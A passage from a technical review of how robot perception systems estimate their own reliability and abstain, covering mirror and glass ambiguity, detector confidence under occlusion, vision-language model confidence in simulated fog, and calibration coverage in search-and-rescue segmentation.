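Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that internal activations transferred badly from indoor to outdoor scenes. When they trained only on indoor scenes, the seven numbers alone gave an outdoor AUSE of 0.216. Adding VGGT's camera activations raised it to 0.361, which is worse than VGGT's own confidence. In contrast, the HardMatch probe succeeded on PhotoTourism. HardMatch covers many kinds of images, while 7-Scenes covers only a few rooms, and a probe trained on varied failures may be less likely to overfit to one setting.

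GeoCond's results also support the explanation that rotation averaging showed no gain because too few poses were bad. On the outdoor scenes, where 22% of pairs fail badly, weighting poses by predicted reliability reduced the median rotation error from 15.1° to 12.7°, although the confidence intervals overlap. On the indoor scenes, which had fewer bad poses, the gain was not significant.

They also used the score to decide whether to take more pictures. The system stopped once its combined uncertainty for the set fell below a threshold, and it needed about 3.0 images on average to match the accuracy of using all eight. The same rule needed 3.85 images with VGGT's confidence, and the best fixed number was 4.

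### An internal signal with a decision rule

*VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (Maggio and Carlone, 2026) already uses VGGT's activations to reject false loop closures on a moving robot. A loop closure is a link that SLAM software adds between old and new images when a robot returns to a place it has seen before. The software then corrects the map to fit the link, so a false one distorts the whole map. Maggio and Carlone noticed that in attention layer 22 of VGGT, a patch in one image attends strongly to the matching patch in the other, even on a blank wall. They used this pattern to compute a match score that needs no training.

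A separate image-retrieval network proposes the links, and the system adds one only if its match score is high enough. In one example, the retrieval network linked two similar-looking but different office cubicles with high confidence, and the low match score revealed the error. Maggio and Carlone ran the system in real time on a ground robot.

The layer-22 score tests whether VGGT finds corresponding surfaces, so it could still accept a link with the wrong relative pose if the images overlap. *V3DSAM* (2026) instead checks both semantic and geometric agreement. On a small set of 15 proposed links, the joint check rejected all four false links and kept all eleven true ones, while each check alone accepted two false links. The resulting camera paths were about as accurate as those obtained with the layer-22 score.

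## Mirrors, screens and glass, where one image cannot settle the geometry

A probe can detect an error only if the images contain some sign of it, and in some scenes they contain none. A corridor can look the same in an image whether it is seen through an open doorway, through a window, in a mirror or on a display. A robot that drives forward passes through the doorway but hits the window, mirror or display. If the images are identical, no network can distinguish these cases from one image, and neither can any confidence score computed from it.

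The robot needs the distance to the first physical surface, which *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) defines as the nearest surface that would stop a physical probe. For the oil painting that VGGT reconstructed as a scene with depth, this surface is the canvas. The paper's method, Intervene3D, moves the camera to find out which explanation of the image is right, and abstains if no available movement could settle it.

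### Four explanations of the same view

Intervene3D compares four hypotheses about a region of the image. All four predict the same first image, so they can differ only in what they predict the camera will see after it moves.

| Hypothesis | First physical surface | Effect of a sideways step |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | the corridor itself | near parts shift more than far parts |
| Display | the panel | the picture moves as one flat sheet |
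| Mirror | the mirror glass | same as an opening, but the robot's reflection may come into view |
| Pane | the window glass | same as an opening |

An opening and a display differ by parallax. When the camera moves sideways by a distance $B$, a point at depth $Z$ shifts by about $fB/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Two real points at depths $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ therefore shift relative to each other, while two points on a flat picture do not, apart from the distortion of the whole sheet. To make this difference exceed $\delta$ pixels, the camera has to move by more than

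$$B_{\min} = \frac{\delta}{f\,\lvert 1/Z_1 - 1/Z_2 \rvert}$$

With a focal length of 320 pixels and a threshold of 1 pixel, a robot has to move its camera 1.25 cm to tell a scene with points at 2 m and 4 m from a picture of it. If the points are at 2 m and 2.03 m, the camera has to move 42 cm, so a robot that can move only 30 cm can't tell the two apart.

A robot can't tell a mirror from an opening by parallax alone, because a reflected corridor shifts exactly as a real one would. It needs another cue, most obviously its own reflection. A clear pane is even harder to tell from an opening, because in the basic model, which ignores reflections from the glass, both produce the same images however the camera moves.

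### The abstention rule

Intervene3D starts from a depth estimate of the first image and predicts the new view for each hypothesis under each motion in a fixed set. In simulation, the 33 options are steps of 5 to 30 cm along three axes, turns of 5° or 10°, and staying put.

The separability $\Delta_{ij}(a)$ measures how different the views predicted by hypotheses $i$ and $j$ are after motion $a$. In simulation, it is the root-mean-square distance in pixels between the two predicted positions of each point, plus 4 pixels for every point that is visible under only one of the two hypotheses. The system abstains if

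$$\min_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{C}}\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \Delta_{ij}(a) < \epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of motions, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the pairs of hypotheses still in contention, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold of 1 pixel. The inner maximum is the identifiability of a pair, that is, how far apart the best available motion can push its two predictions. One pair that no motion separates is enough to trigger abstention.

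Suppose a robot faces an opening, a display or a mirror, and can either step left or raise its camera. The separability values, in pixels, are invented.

| Pair | Step left | Raise camera | Identifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and display | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Opening and mirror | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Display and mirror | 9 | 7 | 9 |

The smallest identifiability is 4 pixels, which is above the threshold, so the scene is resolvable. If the surface were a mirror, raising the camera would bring one point of the robot's reflection into view, but stepping left would not.

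The robot makes only one motion in these experiments, and Karim and colleagues compare two rules for choosing it. Under the summed rule, the robot chooses the motion whose column has the largest total. Stepping left totals 18 and raising the camera totals 14, so it steps left. Under the maximin rule, it chooses the motion whose smallest entry is largest. That entry is 0 for stepping left and 3 for raising the camera, so it raises the camera.

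If the region is an opening, the view after raising the camera matches the opening hypothesis exactly and differs from the display prediction by 3 pixels and the mirror prediction by 4. Intervene3D multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by $e^{-r}$, where $r$ is its mismatch in pixels, and rescales the results to add up to 1. From equal starting probabilities, the opening ends up at 94%. After a step to the left, the opening and the mirror would fit equally well, at 50% each. The system abstains on ties, so the summed rule, which selects the step to the left, would make it abstain in a scene that raising the camera could have resolved.

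If the camera cannot be raised, no available motion can distinguish the opening from the mirror. Both have an identifiability of 0, and the robot must abstain if either is real. If the region is a display, however, a step to the left rules out both the opening and the mirror, so the robot can answer.

### Results on simulated scenes

Karim and colleagues first left out the pane and tested the other three hypotheses on simulated scenes whose first images matched to within a tiny fraction of a pixel. As expected, a classifier that saw only the first image performed at chance, with 33.3% accuracy. The robot's available motions could distinguish the three hypotheses in 62.8% of the scenes. The remaining scenes included mirrors that never showed the robot's reflection and displays that adjusted their picture to the viewer's position.

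Every answer was correct under all four rules for choosing the motion, so the rules differed only in how often they led to an answer. The last column is calculated from the other figures, and an abstention is warranted there if no available motion could have resolved the scene.

| Rule | Answered share | Abstentions on resolvable scenes | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random motion | 20.9% | 67% | about 47% |
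| Largest step | 39.6% | 37% | about 62% |
| Summed | 43.1% | 31% | about 65% |
| Maximin | 61.0% | 3% | about 95% |

Errors of 1 cm and half a degree in carrying out the motion lowered the summed rule's share of correct answers only slightly, from 43.1% to 41.0%. That test did not include the maximin rule. Allowing sideways steps of up to 1 m raised the share of resolvable scenes to 72.8%, and abstentions under the maximin rule fell from 39.0% to 29.3%.

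Karim and colleagues also measured the false physical certainty rate, which is the share of unresolvable scenes that get a confident answer. With the summed rule, the rate was 76.4% without abstention and 0% with it.

Both figures need some care because the same computation decides which scenes count as unresolvable and when the system abstains. With exact landmarks, this makes the 0% true by construction, as Karim and colleagues acknowledge. In a more informative test, they added errors of 0.6 pixels to the points' positions and 2% to their depths. The rate stayed at 0%, and 99.6% of answers were correct.

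The 76.4% depends on a low confidence threshold. An answer counts as confident if its probability exceeds 0.45, so a 50% tie between an opening and a mirror qualifies. The classifier that saw only the first image always answered, but its rate was 0% because its probabilities stayed below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, many of the 76.4% would probably have counted as guesses. They would still be wrong about half the time, and a robot that must pick one answer would act on them.

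### Clear glass and curved mirrors

Adding the pane as a fourth hypothesis makes the system much less useful. An opening and a clear pane produce the same images, so the system abstains on every opening and every pane. Abstaining is correct given the evidence, but a robot that stops whenever it abstains would never drive through an open doorway.

Real glass reflects a little light, which can help. Karim and colleagues simulated panes that reflected 5.4–13.8% of the light that hit them head-on, enough for the robot's brighter markers to appear in the glass. Some motion could then resolve 48.1% of the openings and 22.7% of the panes. The share of resolvable mirrors fell from 69.3% to 25.2%, because a pane now showed some of the same reflections as a mirror. The result for panes depends on the robot carrying both bright and dim markers. If all its markers have at least a quarter of full contrast,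 no pane is resolvable.

All four hypotheses assume flat surfaces. Karim and colleagues therefore added an adequacy test, which abstains if even the best hypothesis misses the new view by more than 2 pixels. On strongly curved mirrors, the test cut wrong answers from 56.8% of scenes to 12.4%. It helped less on a broader group of gently curved mirrors, curved displays and water-like surfaces, where wrong answers fell from 62.5% to 49.1%. For the water-like surface, a flat hypothesis fitted within 2 pixels in about 96% of scenes, so the test rarely led to abstention.

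A hypothesis for curved mirrors solves the problem only if its curvature is right. Every answer on curved-mirror scenes was correct when the system used the true curvature, but it was wrong on 43% of those scenes when it used a typical value. So a robot can pass the adequacy test with a wrong explanation if that explanation predicts nearly the same views.

### Depth networks on real pictures and mirrors

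Karim and colleagues used 404 photographs of printed sheets, posters and monitors to test twelve released networks that estimate depth from a single image. They counted a network as fooled by a photograph if its median relative error was larger inside the printed or displayed picture than outside it. On average, the networks were fooled by 33.4% of the photographs.

The "fooled" label does not measure whether errors are too large for a robot's task. Errors of 3% inside the picture and 2% outside count as being fooled, although many robots could tolerate them, while errors of 20% inside and 25% outside do not count.

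Mirror3D is a collection of indoor images in which people marked the plane of each mirror, because depth sensors are unreliable there. On 123 of these images, the networks placed the first surface behind the glass 36.9% of the time on average. A robot relying on that estimate would expect free space where there is a mirror. The rate ranged from 19.5% for UniDepth v2 to 66.7% for the smallest version of Metric3D.

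The differences between networks suggest that interpreting a single image better does help on real photographs, which usually include clues such as a frame, a bezel or a bit of wall. The simulated scenes left out such clues by design. Size alone did not help, since DepthPro, with 952 million parameters, failed on 27.5% of the pictures, and the smallest Depth Anything V2, with about 25 million, failed on 28.2%.

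### Does moving the camera help on real images?

Karim and colleagues had photographs of some picture scenes from several positions and treated them as if the camera had moved. They compared only two hypotheses, an opening and a flat panel, and the panel was always correct. They placed the panel by fitting a plane to the network's predicted depth in a 24-pixel-wide ring around the picture. One camera movement reduced the median error of the reported surface from 4.35% to 2.98%, and the median improved for all twelve networks.

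The choice between the hypotheses was less reliable. The hypotheses differed by more than 2% about the surface in 663 picture-network pairs, and the system chose the panel in 64.4% of these. It never abstained when all the photographs were available, so it withheld none of the roughly 236 wrong choices.

A likely reason is that separability measures how different two predicted views are without allowing for errors in the camera's estimated position. The typical registration error was 0.80 pixels, not far below the threshold of 1 pixel. Karim and colleagues found that the system chose correctly less often where this error was larger. On a robot, the threshold would presumably have to rise with the uncertainty of the camera pose, but models such as VGGT give no confidence for the pose.

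With one pair of stereo cameras 6.3 cm apart, the system abstained on 69.8% of combinations. When it answered, it was correct 64–73% of the time for sheets, posters and monitors that took up part of the frame, but only 2.5% of the time for monitors that filled it. A monitor that fills the frame stands in front of the wall, so a plane fitted to the ring around it lies too far back.

The thresholds also matter more for the stereo photographs than in simulation. Changing $\epsilon$ from 0.25 to 3 pixels did not affect the simulated results, because most pairs were either far apart or identical. For the photographs, Karim and colleagues set the threshold at 2 grey levels in advance. The median separability was 1.35, so lowering the threshold to that value would have made the system answer about half of the time instead of 30%.

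These tests also gave the system information that a robot would not normally have. People had outlined the pictures beforehand, and a stereo reference outside each outline set the scale of the network's depth estimates. A robot would have to find suspicious regions itself and get its scale from another sensor.

Mirrors are a better test of abstention. Karim and colleagues used 30 indoor video scenes in which the robot's or operator's reflection gave no usable cue, so the system could not distinguish a mirror from an opening. The system abstained on 75.8% of combinations. It gave a confidently wrong surface, meaning an answer more than 10% away from the mirror, on 5.0%, compared with 35.3% for the networks alone.

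Most of that drop comes from answering less often. Abstaining equally often at random would have lowered the rate to about 8.5%. About 21% of the answers the system gave were still wrong, compared with 35.3% for the networks. The system answered only where all hypotheses placed the surface within 2% of each other. But it builds every hypothesis from the same initial depth estimate, so they can all place the surface at a similar wrong distance.

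In another test, a small light fixed to the camera supplied the missing cue. With a hand-held depth camera facing a wall mirror, the system chose correctly in 87.7% of 324 combinations under the maximin rule and 86.4% under the summed rule. Choosing the largest motion was correct in 55.6%, and choosing at random in 33.3%. The recording covers only one mirror, but it suggests that a robot could recognise mirrors by carrying a lamp and moving to bring the lamp's reflection into view.

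### Predicting the same failures without moving

A learned failure predictor takes less effort to use than moving the camera, and it can work quite well on real images. Karim and colleagues trained one on the internal features of the smallest Depth Anything V2. It predicted which images would cause the network to fail with an AUROC of 0.863. Keeping the 70% of images with the lowest predicted risk reduced the failure rate from 35.0% to 18.7%. These figures exclude monitors that filled only part of the frame.

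They also trained a classifier on measurements such as texture, the network's confidence and the gap between its predicted depth and a flat plane. These measurements included the photometric comparison from the stereo pair, so the classifier used more than one image. Its AUROC was 0.859 across all types of picture, on networks and scenes absent from its training data.

Within a single type, the score fell to about 0.70. Part of the pooled score therefore came from telling posters apart from monitors, which fool networks less often. The same effect separated the lit and dim bins in the ten-estimate example.

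| Failure predictor | Printed sheets | Posters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.70 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Disagreement between the two stereo views | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Disagreement among the twelve networks | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Consistency checks were much weaker. For the stereo check, Karim and colleagues applied the same network to both photographs and compared the results. A network that predicts the depth of a real corridor for a poster of one in the left view is likely to do the same in the right view, and twelve networks can all make this mistake, so agreement is poor evidence of correct depth.

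Intervene3D checks which hypothesis best predicts the second photograph, rather than using the network to estimate depth again. This also produces a replacement for the wrong surface, which a failure predictor does not.

Replacing every suspicious region with a flat panel is risky. When Karim and colleagues did this with a general-purpose object detector, the surface got worse in 52.7% of the stereo combinations. With Intervene3D, which kept the network's depth whenever it abstained, the surface got worse in 0.8%. This comparison favours cautious methods, because Intervene3D changed far fewer surfaces. Keeping the original depth after an abstention is reasonable only for measuring accuracy, because a robot that did so would still act on the estimate in question.

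### Robots that met glass and mirrors

No robot has yet used Intervene3D to decide whether to move forward, but a test at a university in Sydney shows the kind of failure it would need to prevent. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026), a four-legged Spot robot searched for objects such as a fridge or a laptop. It built its map from the measurements of a RealSense D435 depth camera and planned its path with standard navigation software.

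In two of 66 trials, the camera failed to register the glass wall of an office. The search software chose a goal inside the office, and because the glass was missing from the map, the planner drew a path straight through it. The Spot robot's own collision detection did not react either, and an operator stopped the robot before it reached the wall both times. No automatic stage caught the error, though two trials near the same kind of wall don't give a general failure rate.

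Chua and colleagues conclude that the system needs close supervision until it can handle transparent surfaces. They suggest combining the camera's measurements with a network's depth estimate, as in *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026). In maps of two campus lobbies, that method filled in glass doors that raw sensor depth had left as holes. It depends on the network placing the glass correctly, and the results on mirrors and pictures give some reason to doubt that it will.

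Mirrors also disrupt robot arms whose software turns images into actions without reporting depth. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the π0.5 model on a real Franka arm, with tasks such as stacking blocks. The model succeeded in 77.5% of trials without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop.

A mirror is a physical obstacle as well as a source of false images. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues ran 120 matched simulated trials for each of two models, placing either two mirrors or two matte panels of the same shape around the workspace. In 25 trials, the first model failed with the mirrors but succeeded with the panels, and in 2 the reverse happened. For the second model, the counts were 42 and 3. Together with the overall success rates, these counts imply that the first model succeeded in 67.5%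 of trials with nothing added, about 34% with the panels and 15% with the mirrors. The second succeeded in 60.8% with nothing added, about 39% with the panels and 6.7% with the mirrors. Obstruction therefore accounts for a large part of the drop, and the reflections made it considerably worse. In a separate test on a mirrored tabletop, the success rate of the model VPP2 fell from 97.8% to 4.4%, and in 95.6% of runs it closed its gripper and lifted without enclosing the object.

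Touch can supply evidence that images lack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the simulated arm by calling motion tools, hit the mirrors in 85% of its runs with two mirrors, more often than any other model. Yet its success rate fell only from 65.0% to 52.5%. In another test, where the task was to push an object away from its reflection, Liu and colleagues observed that the model repeatedly changed its path after touching the mirror. The models had different execution budgets, so the comparison between them is not controlled.

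*Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that checks for suspected glass by touch. A camera-based detector marks possible glass, and the software estimates the surface's position from its visible edges. The drone then approaches slowly with two flexible sensors in front, each weighing 3.3 g. If a sensor bends, the software adds the glass to the map and plans a way around it. If the drone reaches the expected position without contact, the software discards the suspected surface.

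In Intervene3D's terms, touch is an additional action that distinguishes a pane of glass from an opening, which no camera motion can do in the basic model. Touch makes abstaining in front of a possible doorway much less of a drawback, because the robot can then check whether the way is open. However, the drone touches only surfaces that its detector has already marked, so an office wall like the one in Sydney would still be dangerous if the detector missed it.

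## Detectors and vision-language models that stay confident when they cannot see

In the mirror scenes, the first image lacked the decisive evidence. Clutter and fog remove evidence gradually, so a detector's confidence could fall as the evidence disappears, but in two experiments from 2026 it mostly did not. A third study, on search-and-rescue perception, shows how a detector can look well calibrated because it leaves most of the scene unlabelled.

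### A target hidden behind similar objects

An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a phrase such as "soup can" and outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (Yuanzhi He, 2026) tested whether the confidence of one such detector, Grounding DINO, falls when other objects hide the target.

The main experiment used simulated tables. The target was a soup can, a milk carton or a tomato-sauce can, and 3, 6, 9 or 12 other food items stood between it and the camera. Each combination had 25 random scenes, for a total of 300. The simulator identifies which pixels belong to the target, so measuring visibility did not require a detector. A target counted as visible if at least 40 of its pixels were in view, compared with about 209 when the other items stood around it in a ring. Grounding DINO counted as having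 found the target if its highest confidence exceeded 0.35.

| Items in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target visible from the fixed camera | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Target visible from the best of 24 other views | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding DINO's mean confidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Confidence above 0.35 | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

In the densest scenes the target was below the visibility limit 88% of the time, and Grounding DINO still passed its threshold in 91% of those scenes. Its boxes were on other items. The share of confident boxes that overlapped the target by more than half fell from 29% with three items to zero with twelve. (The 29% is low because the box often enclosed the whole cluster, so Grounding DINO was not locating the target well even in plain view.)

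The training loss in *Grounding DINO* (2023) rewards accurate boxes and a good match between each box and the words of the query, but nothing in the training ties confidence to visibility. A high score for a neighbouring can is therefore close to a correct answer, because the image does contain something that matches the words. The presence score of SAM 3, a model that outlines objects named in a phrase, has a similar meaning, since it is trained to predict whether the named concept appears anywhere in the image (*SAM 3*, 2025).

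### Why "look again if unsure" rarely fires

Suppose a robot moves its camera for another look whenever the confidence is 0.35 or lower. The percentages above mean that the target is hidden in 66 of the 75 densest scenes. The robot would take another look in 6 of those 66 scenes and act on the first view in the other 60. All six extra looks would be warranted, so abstention precision is 100%, but abstention recall is 9%.

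Over all densities, confidence distinguished hidden targets from visible ones no better or worse than guessing (AUROC 0.50), so the paper's description of the rule as "inverted" is too strong. Raising the threshold doesn't fix the rule either, because at the two higher thresholds tested, Grounding DINO passed only 47% and 16% of the scenes without occlusion. The robot would often keep moving its camera when the target was in plain view.

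The same scores also distort measurements of how much a second look helps. He defines the benefit of moving the camera as

$$B = P(\text{success from the best view}) - P(\text{success from the fixed view})$$

Moving the camera helps most in the densest scenes, where it raises the share of scenes with a visible target from 12% to 100%, a benefit of 88 points. If success is instead defined as detector confidence above 0.35, the fixed view already succeeds in 92% of these scenes, so the measured benefit is 8 points, the maximum possible. A researcher who relied on the detector to judge the result would wrongly conclude that moving the camera hardly matters in these scenes.

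Confidence can also fall when the target is still visible. With the twelve items in a ring around the target, the target stayed visible in all but one scene, but Grounding DINO's confidence passed its threshold in only about 40% of scenes. The rule would then move the camera unnecessarily in many scenes.

Two other detectors, OWLv2 and SAM 3, could not locate a heavily occluded target. OWLv2's mean confidence fell from 0.12 to 0.04 as the clutter grew, and its AUROC for detecting hidden targets was 0.76. But a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the visible targets also accepted 95% of the densest scenes. SAM 3's presence score was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46. Both detectors placed all their confident detections on the target when three items were in front of it, and none when there were twelve.

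Remembering where the target was before it disappeared from view helped only modestly. When the remembered position was exact, its distance from OWLv2's box had an AUROC of 0.72. A ten-pixel error in that position reduced the AUROC to 0.53, because an object in front of the target occupies nearly the same place in the image.

Grounding DINO's flat confidence extended beyond the three food items. In 720 further scenes with nine kinds of target, its confidence depended more on what the target was than on whether the camera could see the target. Cream cheese was never visible from the fixed camera but received a confidence of 0.60, while ketchup was visible in 88% of its scenes and received 0.39. In a second simulator with household objects, the correlation between confidence and visibility was 0.08.

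Results on real video are more mixed. In 40 clips from the DAVIS benchmark, Grounding DINO's mean confidence fell from 0.73 to 0.53 when most of the tracked object was out of view. It still reported the object in 99% of the 138 occluded frames, and 94% of those boxes missed it. He attributes the misses to other objects of the same category, but 99 of the frames came from clips with only one such object, and the box missed in 92% of those. Some boxes may have counted as misses because they were drawn around the full extent of a mostly hidden object and overlapped poorly with the small part still in view.

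In 40 more simulated scenes, software that moved the camera to search other views and combined the best three located a soup can every time, compared with 5% of the time from the fixed view. However, the median position error was 9.8 cm, far too large for the gripper, which has 4 cm of jaw travel. No robot attempted a grasp, and the study did not measure how long the extra views would take. It also focused on targets hidden behind similar objects, so confidence might drop more usefully when a can is behind a cereal box.

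### Fog and water on a scale in metres

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) tested five small open models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, on everyday photographs with increasing amounts of simulated fog. They drew a red box around one object in each of 1,000 photographs and asked what it was, with four possible answers, so guessing is right 25% of the time. They tested one model on only the first 600 photographs and another on only the first 400.

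The fog follows a standard physical model, which mixes the true colour $J$ of a point at distance $z$ with the colour $A$ of the fog:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-3.912\,z/V}$$

Here $t$ is the share of the original contrast that survives, and $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which 2% survives. Fauzan and Surya lowered $V$ in eight steps from 250 m to 1.95 m. For a point 13.8 m away, the typical depth in their photographs, 42% of the contrast survives at a visibility of 62.5 m, 3% at 15.6 m and 0.1% at 7.8 m. At 0.1%, the difference between black and white is smaller than one grey level in an ordinary image file, so there is nothing left to recognise at that distance.

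The internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four options add up to 1. The table compares a typical model with the exception, SmolVLM2-2.2B (Smol-2.2B).

| | Clear | 62.5 m | 15.6 m | 7.8 m | 1.95 m | Blank grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, internal confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
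| Smol-2.2B, accuracy | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Smol-2.2B, internal confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

At 1.95 m, all five models were as inaccurate as they were on a blank image, but the four confident models still had mean internal confidence between 0.68 and 0.84.

Fauzan and Surya measured the lag as the ratio between two visibilities: the one at which accuracy had fallen halfway from its clear-weather value to chance, and the one at which confidence had done the same. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy passed its halfway point of 0.62 at a visibility of 12.4 m. Its confidence had nearly the same halfway point but stayed above it even at 1.95 m, so the lag was at least 12.4/1.95, or 6.4. For the confident models as a group, it was at least 6.2.

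Confidence probably would not catch up in thicker fog, since Qwen3-VL-2B had a confidence of 0.82 even on a blank image. "Lag" is therefore probably the wrong word, and the factor of 6.2 mainly reflects where the test stopped.

A threshold on internal confidence could still help in light fog. Qwen3-VL-2B's confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.98 at 62.5 m, 0.89 at 15.6 m and 0.53 at 1.95 m. For three of the models, answers with confidence of at least 0.9 were correct only 45 to 50% of the time in the murkier half of the fog and water images.

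Smol-2.2B's confidence fell almost together with its accuracy, lagging by a factor of about 1.2. It was underconfident in clear images, at 0.70 for an accuracy of 0.85, and somewhat overconfident at the end. In a second task, the models had to say whether the boxed object belonged to a named category. Smol-2.2B was not an exception there, as its confidence stayed between 0.72 and 0.79 while its accuracy fell to chance.

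Stated confidence was no better for most models. In the thickest fog, it averaged 90% or more for three of the four confident models and 61% for the fourth, Qwen3-VL-4B. Telling two of the models to give a low number if the image was unclear did not lower their stated confidence.

Results were similar for the underwater images, with accuracy reaching its halfway point at visibilities between 20.5 and 38.6 m. These distances aren't comparable with those in fog because visibility is defined differently. The simulation also models only how pure water absorbs light, not the effect of the particles that make real water murky.

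The experiment used the released models unchanged and did not train any of these confidences to reflect visibility. Internal confidence comes from predicting the next piece of text, and is rescaled so that all the probability is divided among the four answers. The results are also limited by the use of simulated fog and by distances in metres that rely on estimated depths. Larger models than those tested may behave differently, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

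Expressing fog as visibility in metres reveals a weakness in common robustness tests. Fauzan and Surya matched the five fog levels in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, to visibilities of 55 to 110 m. All five models kept nearly their full accuracy at every level, so a developer who tested only those levels would conclude that the models cope well with fog.

### Offering the model a way to decline

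Adding a fifth answer, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", changed the models' behaviour much more than asking them to state their confidence did. The four confident models chose it for 1 to 4% of the clear images and 85 to 97% of the images at 7.8 m. As the images became less clear, use of this answer reached its halfway point slightly before accuracy did.

The wording of the option to decline affects how often a model chooses it. With "I don't know" instead, Qwen3-VL-2B declined only 53% of the time at 7.8 m and never more than 30% under water. Smol-2.2B declined too often, choosing the longer option for 96% of the clear images. An engineer would have to test the wording on each model, much as they would have to fit a threshold.

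The form of the question matters even more. When asked to confirm or reject a named category, the confident models almost never declined to answer. In thick fog they answered "no" to nearly everything, with an internal confidence of 0.92 or more. A robot that asks such a model whether a boxed shape is a person could get a confident "no" just because fog hides the shape.

### A good calibration score for 1% of the scene

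A detector that reports nothing about a region has abstained there, although the rest of the robot may not detect the abstention. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, found an example in software for a search-and-rescue robot. They tested YOLOv8m-seg, a network that outlines objects and surfaces, on 52 simulated images of a disaster arena and 72 photographs of a physical copy of it. The study changed the kind of image rather than gradually hiding anything.

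| | Simulated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels labelled | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy on scored pixels | 54.0% | 98.5% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.448 | 0.035 |

The ECE of 0.035 on real photographs covers only about 217,500 pixels, roughly 0.3% of the total, because a pixel counts only if YOLO labels it and its true class is grass, gravel or wood. YOLO labelled these pixels with a confidence close to 1 and was nearly always right, which makes the network appear far better calibrated on real photographs than on simulated ones. The ECE does not measure calibration on the remaining pixels.

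This can easily happen in the ten-estimate example, where the ECE over all ten estimates was 0.246. A system that answered only estimate 1, with its confidence of 0.98 and its correct depth, would have an ECE of 0.02 and an answered share of 0.1. A report of calibration should therefore include the answered share, which Argüello Ron and colleagues call "emission coverage".

BCPNN, a terrain classifier in the same study, had to classify every image patch it received. Its accuracy was 60% in simulation and 58% on photographs, and its ECE rose from 0.385 to 0.403. Its ECE did not improve in the same way because it could not drop the difficult patches.

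Some of the unlabelled 99% is not abstention, because YOLO's nine classes do not include plain ground and it could never have labelled those pixels correctly. Most of the drop from 6.0% to 1.0% comes from one class, S100, which is specific to search and rescue and shrank from 5.2% of all pixels to 0.5%. The labels for grass, gravel and wood together fell from about 0.7% to 0.4%, so YOLO did label less terrain in the photographs, but by a factor of about two rather than six.

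The software kept every detection with a confidence above 0.001, so a cautious threshold did not cause the lack of detections either. YOLO's confidence scores rate the objects it detects, not how much of the scene it can interpret. The exact figures are uncertain because the data came from one arena and few images, and the 95% interval for the simulated ECE runs from 0.266 to 0.572.

The usual calibration metrics for detectors also do not penalize missed objects. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a missed object has no confidence value, and that versions of ECE for detectors can replace accuracy with precision, the share of reported detections that are correct. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) criticizes such scores for ignoring everything the detector treats as background, which includes the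 objects it misses.

If a robot's planner treats unlabelled pixels as empty ground, the robot may drive into areas where the model abstained. An occupancy map could prevent this if it keeps unlabelled regions marked as not yet observed. Argüello Ron and colleagues suggest triggering a fallback when the share of labelled pixels collapses, but they did not test such a rule.

Correcting the confidences doesn't solve the problem. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant to soften its confidence. When fitted on the simulated images, it raised YOLO's ECE on the photographs from 0.035 to 0.642, because it lowered confidences that were already nearly right. It did reduce BCPNN's ECE on the photographs, from 0.403 to 0.067. But it couldn't add a label to a pixel that had none for either network.

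### Visibility estimates, degraded training data and a second sensor

Fauzan and Surya propose estimating visibility separately and abstaining before the model receives the question. This would avoid relying on the model's confidence, but they have not tested it. A single visibility estimate for the fog would not be enough, because contrast in their formula also depends on the distance to the object. At a visibility of 7.8 m, a cup 2 m away keeps 37% of its contrast, while an object at 13.8 m has vanished. The abstention rule would therefore need a rough distance to the object, perhaps from a map or another sensor. It would not help with clutter, where the air is clear and the robot needs to know how much of a particular object, such as a can, is in view.

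Training on degraded images is better supported, though mostly for accuracy. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulated 666 driving scenes in clear air and three densities of fog. Detectors trained on a mix of densities located vehicles better than those trained on one, and training on foggy images worked better than removing the fog first. Visibility in their densest fog was 50 m, or about 65 m by Fauzan and Surya's definition, so it was much thinner than the fog in which the vision-language models failed. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) trained a detector for very heavy fog. In its example image, that detector found more objects than one trained on clear images, but the paper also reports that training on light or moderate fog sometimes worked as well or better. Neither result shows that a detector becomes less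 confident when it can no longer see an object.

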